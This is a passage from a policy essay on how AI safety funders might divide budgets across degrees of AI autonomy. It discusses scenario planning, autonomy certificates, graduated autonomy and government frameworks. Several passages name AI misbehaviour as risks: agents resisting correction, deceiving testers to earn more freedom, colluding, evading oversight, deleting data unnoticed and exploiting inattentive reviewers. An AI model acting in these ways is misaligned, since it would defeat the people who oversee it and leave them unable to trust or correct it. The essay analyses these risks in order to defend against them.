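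The plan loses much only if both conditions hold. If workflow-directed work has no special advantage in the middle, the plan loses only 0.5% even when 70% of the harm is there. If only 10% of the harm is there, the plan loses at most 0.7%. A funder with this table would know to investigate how much of the harm is in the middle and whether workflow-directed work has a special advantage there, rather than the probability of the agents world.

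*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) describes how the US Bureau of Reclamation used the same approach on a much larger scale for the Colorado River. The agency modeled the river in 24,000 futures that differed in climate, demand for water and political response to a crisis. The analysts mapped the futures by the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight years. They then sorted the futures into four groups by how large a response each would require, from business as usual to a complete transformation, rather than choosing a wet world and a dry world in advance.

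The approach needs a model that links decisions to results, and nobody has a model of AI harm comparable to the agency's models of the river. Running a bad model 24,000 times would only give a false impression of accuracy. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) also points out that the method usually takes a lot of computing, and that testing too few futures can make the resulting scenarios statistically unreliable. For now, AI safety funders are probably better off with a small table of rough guesses, as long as they remember that the numbers are guesses.

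### The defence of two simple scenarios

Two scenarios are easy to produce and remember. Lempert accepts that decision makers can take in only a limited amount of information, and that a vivid story can make an unfamiliar future seem real enough for managers to take seriously. Contrasting scenarios can also help people who disagree to work together, because each of them can find a future that fits their expectations. A foundation's board might learn much more from asking whether each of its grants would still help if AI agents ran for months without supervision than from studying a table with 81 rows.

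Some experimental evidence supports using scenarios as stress tests. Lempert reports a 2017 study by Gong and colleagues, who asked people to manage a fishery under a lot of uncertainty. Only 5% of the available options held up in the worst cases. People whose software showed them scenarios chose robust options more often, and paid more attention to the worse cases, than those shown forecasts. But the study doesn't show that two scenarios are better than three or four, and a two-scenario plan that assigns a probability to each scenario is also partly a forecast.

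A simple plan also needs fewer guesses, which is an advantage because nobody has good evidence for any of the numbers in the allocation model. With three kinds of work, the two-scenario version needs seven numbers, one to divide the harm and six for coverage. The version with three degrees of autonomy needs 11. If planners used all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, with only three levels for each, they would have 81 possible profiles and need 323 numbers.

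Planning for the middle with wrong estimates can lose more value than ignoring it. If a planner believes that half of the harm comes from the middle and adopts the best budget for that, but the true figure is 10%, the planner loses about 9% of the attainable value. The two-scenario plan would have lost less than 1%. If the planner is right about the harm but wrong to think that workflow-directed work has a special advantage, because every coverage in the middle is the average of the ends, the loss is 14%. The two-scenario planner lost the same amount by making the opposite mistake.

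This is a strong argument against confident guesses and elaborate categories. It is a weaker argument for leaving out the middle, because that also relies on a guess, that nothing special would help there. A planner who knew nothing about where the harm comes from could assume that a third of it comes from each degree of autonomy. With the original coverages, this plan would lose less than 2% if half of the harm were in the middle and less than 4% if a tenth were. If the coverages were wrong too, as in the last example, it would lose about 7%. One rough category for the middle therefore removes most of the risk of a large loss, and adding dozens more would help much less.

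The number of scenarios can also unintentionally influence how likely people think each one is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities. Lempert reports that many users assigned their own, often by counting the scenarios or treating them all as equally likely. If planners do the same with a services world and an agents world, they will give each a 50% probability and leave none for anything in between.

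Scenarios can also be less clear than they appear. Lempert describes a government exercise in which participants split into three groups that interpreted the same scenarios in contradictory ways and then published separate reports. "The agents world" could easily cause the same confusion, because people mean very different things by "agent".

Planners who add more scenarios, such as a middle one, could still miss possibilities that nobody has thought of. Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016), in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, argue that most climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios capture only some of the uncertainty. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a US commission examined 20 scenario studies of national security and found that all extrapolated from existing concerns.

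Lempert distinguishes between using scenarios to work out goals and options and using them to choose between existing options. A pair of extreme scenarios is well suited to the first use because it prompts questions that a funder might otherwise never ask. It is much less suited to dividing a budget, because the right division depends on how much harm each kind of system causes and what would reduce that harm.

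A planner can use more than two scenarios and still keep them memorable. In the style of scenario planning that the oil company Shell made famous, people usually combine the two most important uncertainties into four scenarios. The kettle shop's invoice reader works alone but can't move money, while its payment system can move money but needs a clerk's approval, so using autonomy and efficacy as the two uncertainties would put them in separate scenarios.

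## What would planning by degree of autonomy recommend?

Planners working by degree of autonomy would begin with the systems that people already use or will probably build soon, and ask what each could damage and who would notice. No published plan seems to do this from start to finish. The procedure below combines ideas from risk management, agent design and scenario planning.

1. List the kinds of system that could cause serious harm, with the agentic profile of each.
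2. Estimate which kinds of safety work would reduce harm at which degrees of autonomy.
3. Fund work that helps across most of the range.
4. Fund specialised work where a lot of the harm seems to be.
5. Protect a reserve for very autonomous and capable systems, where the harm may be greatest and the research takes longest.
6. Choose indicators in advance, and decide which results would move money from one area to another.

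### Listing what could go wrong

A funder's list might begin like this, with rough ratings on the four dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

| Kind of system | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives advice | Low | Low | Medium | High | It helps a criminal, or encourages a vulnerable user to harm themselves |
| Fixed chain that pays refunds | High | Medium | Low | Low | It repeats one mistake thousands of times |
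| Workflow in which an employee approves payments | Medium | High | Medium | Low | The employee stops reading the requests |
| Coding agent that runs overnight | High | High | High | Medium | It deletes data and nobody notices until morning |
| Agents from several companies that trade with one another | High | High | High | High | An error spreads and nobody is responsible for the whole |
| Very capable agent with an open-ended goal | High | High | High | High | It resists correction |

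The last two rows have the same profile but need different safeguards, so a funder has to write down the possible harm as well as the profile.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, wrote for organisations that deploy agents, is a good source of questions for such a list. It separates factors that make a mistake worse (access to sensitive data, permission to change records and irreversible actions) from factors that make one more likely (a complicated task, contact with untrusted websites and a high level of autonomy). In this scheme, autonomy makes errors more likely but not more damaging.

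The framework helps a company assess one agent at a time. A funder also needs to know how many such agents are in use and who would bear the harm, because a company may pay little attention to other people's losses.

### Which work helps at which degrees?

The next table gives estimates of how much nine kinds of safety work would help at low, partial and high autonomy. These are judgements, and nobody seems to have measured the effects.

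| Work | Low | Partial | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Much | Much | Much | Criminals can use chatbots, workflows and agents |
| Evaluations of whole systems | Some | Much | Much | A model's risks change when it gets tools and permissions |
| Incident reporting | Much | Much | Some | Ordinary failures recur, so reports help people prevent the next one, but a catastrophe may come without earlier reports |
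| Activity logs | Some | Much | Much | People need a record of steps that nobody watched |
| Permission design | Little | Much | Some | A chatbot without tools has few permissions to limit, and a very capable agent may get around the limits |
| Multi-agent safety | Little | Much | Much | Connected workflows can fail together, and independent agents might collude |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Some | Some | Much | It matters most when people can't judge a system's work by reading it |
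| Approval design, which helps reviewers notice bad requests | Little | Much | Little | It helps only where somebody approves actions |
| Research on deceptive goals | Little | Some | Much | A hidden aim is more dangerous in a system that can act on it unwatched |

Misuse safeguards, evaluations, incident reporting and activity logs help at most levels of autonomy, so a funder would start with them. Approval design is the clearest case for specialised spending on partly autonomous systems. Interpretability and research on deceptive goals are mainly for the most autonomous systems.

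Some ratings could easily change. If people find that models often hide their aims during ordinary supervised work, research on deceptive goals would deserve a higher rating for systems with a moderate degree of autonomy. Permission design would deserve a higher rating for the most autonomous systems if developers learn to build limits that even very capable agents can't get around.

Work that helps everywhere is also a safer choice when nobody knows where the harm comes from. Imagine a broad project that would remove 6% of the harm at every degree of autonomy, and a specialised project that would remove 10% of the harm in the middle and 2% elsewhere. If *m* is the share of harm in the middle, the specialised project removes

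10m + 2(1 − m) = 2 + 8m

per cent of all harm. That is 2.8% if a tenth of the harm is in the middle and 7.6% if seven tenths is. The specialised project is better only if more than half of the harm is there.

A funder who can't tell which of these is closer to the truth should also pay for a survey to find out. If the benefit of safety work grows with the square root of spending, a plan that loses 5% of the attainable value wastes nearly 10% of the money. For a funder with £10 million, preventing that loss would be worth almost five times the cost of a £200,000 survey. The survey should focus on agents that companies run internally or without a person in the session, because existing studies cover them least.

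### A reserve for the far end

A funder who allocates money by recorded harm could gradually underfund work on rare disasters. Suppose partly autonomous systems cause 50 units of harm every year through ordinary mistakes, and each year there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cause 10,000 units. The catastrophe accounts for 100 of the 150 units of harm expected each year, or two-thirds. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the incident reports from those years will contain only ordinary mistakes.

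Practical guidance on agents can easily leave out the high-autonomy end of the range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) consists of a main report on research and a companion report on managing agents. It followed a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion covers agents that malfunction and agents that people misuse or hack, but not agents that work exactly as their engineers intended and still pursue the wrong goals. This is a reasonable limit for practical guidance, and the main report does cover loss of control. But a funder who used only the companion would spend nothing on the problem that most worries people who expect the agents world.

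The reserve should therefore be a separate part of the budget that the funder spends every year and doesn't cut just because incident reports are about something else. The funder should change it only in response to evidence about the far end, such as faster progress towards agents that people can't supervise. The research takes so long that the funder should start spending before that evidence appears.

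No formula gives the right size for the reserve. It depends on how likely and how bad an extreme outcome would be, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the agents world. Planning by degree doesn't remove that disagreement, but it keeps it from determining the rest of the budget.

### Certificates for autonomy

Developers and customers choose how much autonomy a system has, so a funder can also try to influence their choices. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate in a given environment.

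To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with that agent.

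A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, if the kettle shop's supervised loop gained access to a supplier's ordering system, the old tests wouldn't show whether it asked for permission before placing an order. The developer would have to apply again, though Feng and colleagues think a small change might need only a quick review.

Certificates could also help people who combine agents. A group would get nothing done if every agent waited for instructions, and it might be hard to steer or audit if all of them were fully autonomous.

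Certifying an agent's level of autonomy is difficult partly because users can change it, for example by turning on full auto-approval in a coding agent. Certifying only the default setting would reveal little about how experienced users run the agent, while certifying only the most permissive setting would not distinguish cautious users from careless ones. The certificate would probably have to list a level for each setting.

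The autonomy level also leaves out efficacy, so a buyer would need to know what each agent can change as well as how often it asks for human input.

### Can an agent earn autonomy?

The Singapore Consensus recommends graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The report also cites advice from Amazon Web Services to build systems that automatically reduce their own autonomy when they detect a security problem.

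IMDA's framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored its staff's IT support requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act without an engineer, while the person who asked confirms the result and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
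| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between programs | Find the cause and propose a repair, which an engineer has to approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

Dayos says it will reconsider some of the forbidden tasks as safeguards improve, but it doesn't say how much evidence it would want. The amount seems to matter a lot, because if an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent actions, its owner can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*.

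Suppose the kettle shop will stop approving each refund itself once it is confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of them wrong. It needs 300 refunds without a mistake, which takes just over three weeks at 90 refunds a week. A bad message to the entire customer list does much more harm, so the shop wants an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for those messages. That takes 30,000 messages without a mistake, or about 58 years at ten a week. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the shop will see only about 130 messages from each one. Even if none of them contained a mistake, the shop could be confident only that the error rate is below about 2.3%.

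An agent can therefore earn autonomy for frequent actions where mistakes do little harm, but less easily for rare and dangerous ones. For those, the shop can keep the approval step or make the action easier to undo. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that writes a pending note, which a caseworker can correct before it enters the official record. They argue that reducing an agent's power in this way can make more autonomy acceptable.

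*Checkpoints* always stop the agent at the same step, while *escalation* lets the agent decide when it needs help. Escalation interrupts people less often, but it relies on the agent to recognise and report its own limits.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the agent will behave the same way after people stop watching. A deceptive agent might behave well to earn more freedom, and graduated autonomy would then reward the deception. The research priorities in the Singapore Consensus include better tests for models that can tell when someone is testing them. Until such tests exist, a good record is weak evidence about an agent capable of planning such deception.

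### What governments ask for

Governments already use some of these ideas, although few of their rules depend on autonomy alone.

Singapore's advice is the most detailed. Its digital ministry (MDDI) launched IMDA's framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on using agents responsibly. The framework is non-binding guidance that describes four degrees of human involvement, from reviewing every action to observing an agent that needs no approval. It advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to let users add their own limits, such as a maximum price. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the system should refuse the action.

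One of IMDA's case studies comes very close to planning by degree. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on their permissions, the data they can use and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle need an assessment of their likely effects. Before enabling the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its rules while the agent runs.

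The United States has begun with technical standards. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* records that a centre within NIST, the federal standards agency, announced the initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it supports industry-led standards, and NIST's recent work focuses on security, agents' identities and their ability to work together. These standards could make permissions and logs easier to compare, but they don't set duties for each level of autonomy. The Singapore Consensus reports that NIST has also worked with outside organisations on agents' use of tools, and that this work suggests finer grades of trust for different setups.

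The European Union has binding law, but its strictest duties for AI systems depend mainly on what people use them for. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent for a high-risk use will have to meet extra requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. These include human oversight suited to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, under Article 14 of the Act. Autonomy can also help determine whether the general-purpose model behind an agent counts as posing a systemic risk, which brings further duties.

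The details are unsettled, and the Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that the technical standards for high-risk systems, delayed to late 2026, should explicitly address agents, including how people should oversee them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents into nine categories by what they do and matches their actions to legal duties. It also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, could lead agents to evade human oversight.

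These governments mostly look at an agent's actions, use and permissions, and treat autonomy as one factor among several. Their approach supports planning along several dimensions more than along a single scale from service to agent. But Bengio and colleagues observe that governance lags behind how companies grant and adjust autonomy.

### What experts prioritise and who pays

The Singapore Consensus groups its research priorities into seven policy areas, none of which corresponds to a services world or an agents world. The areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control.

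The report recommends a lot of work on partly autonomous systems. For agents in the economy, it recommends controlled environments, defences against hidden instructions, real-time monitoring, tests of several agents together and ways to trace an agent's actions. It also calls for research on how people use agents after release, and on when and how people's oversight of them changes. If this list is representative, experts have not neglected partly autonomous systems, which weakens the claim that thinking in two scenarios has led the field to do so.

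Stated priorities may differ from spending, however, and the available figures don't show how much money goes to partly autonomous systems. The Singapore Consensus attaches no budget to its priorities. The European Commission's guide mentions a recent call for tenders on AI safety, one part of which covers the safety and security of agents, but it gives no amount and doesn't separate agents by autonomy. Michael Dickens's review for Rethink Priorities sorts the field by area of interest, so it doesn't show this spending either.

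Project titles aren't enough to tell how autonomous the systems being studied are. A grant for "agent safety" could pay for protecting an email assistant from fraud or for studying agents far more capable than any that exist. Funders could fix this with little effort by recording the agentic profile of the systems each grant concerns.

Even if philanthropic funders spend little on the middle, companies may spend a lot. The Singapore Consensus describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting agents, so companies that sell agents have good reason to address them. Dayos, for example, saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old support software with its agent, and could pay for its own safety tiers.

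How much companies already spend on a problem matters because returns diminish. If benefit grows with the square root of spending and companies already spend £9 million on one problem, another £1 million raises the benefit from 3 to about 3.16. The same £1 million would raise the benefit from 0 to 1 on an equally important problem that nobody funds, a gain about six times as large.

Companies have less reason to pay for work that mainly helps other people. They may not want to publish their failures, submit to independent tests or prevent losses to strangers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of its 30 products, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Companies may have done some of that work privately, but outsiders can't learn from it. The Singapore Consensus cites a warning from the Cooperative AI Foundation that commercial secrecy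 can make it hard for companies to test how their agents interact.

A foundation should therefore usually leave product reliability to the companies that profit from it. Its money would do more good in independent evaluations, shared incident reports, tests across companies and research on approval that every company can use.

### When to move the money

A funder should choose indicators before the results come in, because an inconvenient number is easy to explain away afterwards. The thresholds below are only examples.

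| Indicator | Result that triggers a change | Change in funding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of irreversible actions that nobody approves beforehand | Doubles in a year | More for permission design and ways to undo actions |
| Share of planted errors that human reviewers catch | Falls below 80% | More for approval design, and for safeguards that don't depend on approval |
| Share of use that runs without a person in the session | Passes half | More for logs and evaluations, less for approval design |
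| Serious incidents that involve several companies' agents | Pass one in ten | More for multi-agent safety |
| What agents can do in tests without their usual restrictions | Includes a dangerous task that was beyond them a year earlier | A larger reserve for the far end |

The last indicator is necessary because permitted autonomy can lag behind ability. A company might keep every approval step for two years while its model becomes able to work without any of them, and then remove them all in one afternoon. A funder who tracked only permitted autonomy would see no change until then. Measures of ability such as METR's time horizons give earlier warning, though they have problems too.

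Companies could also game the levels. If regulators treat agents with an approval step more leniently, a developer can add an approval button that users click without reading. Feng and colleagues worry about such rubber-stamping and about misaligned agents that might exploit inattentive users to gain more autonomy. A developer could also divide one highly autonomous agent into five that each qualify for a lower level, so tests should cover the whole group.

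IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposed actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the agent is good. Reviewers who catch nine mistakes out of ten will reject 9% of actions if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, but only 0.9% if it is wrong 1% of the time, even though they are equally careful in both cases. A company could also raise the rate by telling employees to reject a few harmless proposed actions.

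Planted errors are a better test because they measure whether approval works, which is harder to fake than the existence of an approval step. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A company could do the same with fake payment requests, as long as reviewers can't tell that they are tests and the system never carries them out.

### Which decisions would change?

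A funder who switched from a two-scenario plan to this procedure would make several decisions differently:

- It would pay for research on approval design, which belongs to neither world.
- It would spend some money on finding out which systems people use, what those systems can change and who checks them.
- It would try to influence permissions and default settings, perhaps through certificates, as well as prepare for whatever companies choose.
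- It would move money when an indicator changed, even if nobody's forecast of the agents world had.
- It would keep the reserve for the far end separate from spending on the agents people use now, which a two-scenario plan can easily combine under "agents".

Many other decisions would stay the same. Under either plan, funders would pay for misuse safeguards, evaluations of whole systems, and research on deceptive goals and loss of control. A funder who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely might give that research the same amount as before.

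The switch would matter least to a small foundation that makes two or three grants a year. It can't spread its money over nine kinds of work, and the quality of the applicants will probably matter more than the plan. A government research agency or a large foundation has more to gain, because it can pay for the surveys, protect a reserve for years and persuade companies to share what they measure.
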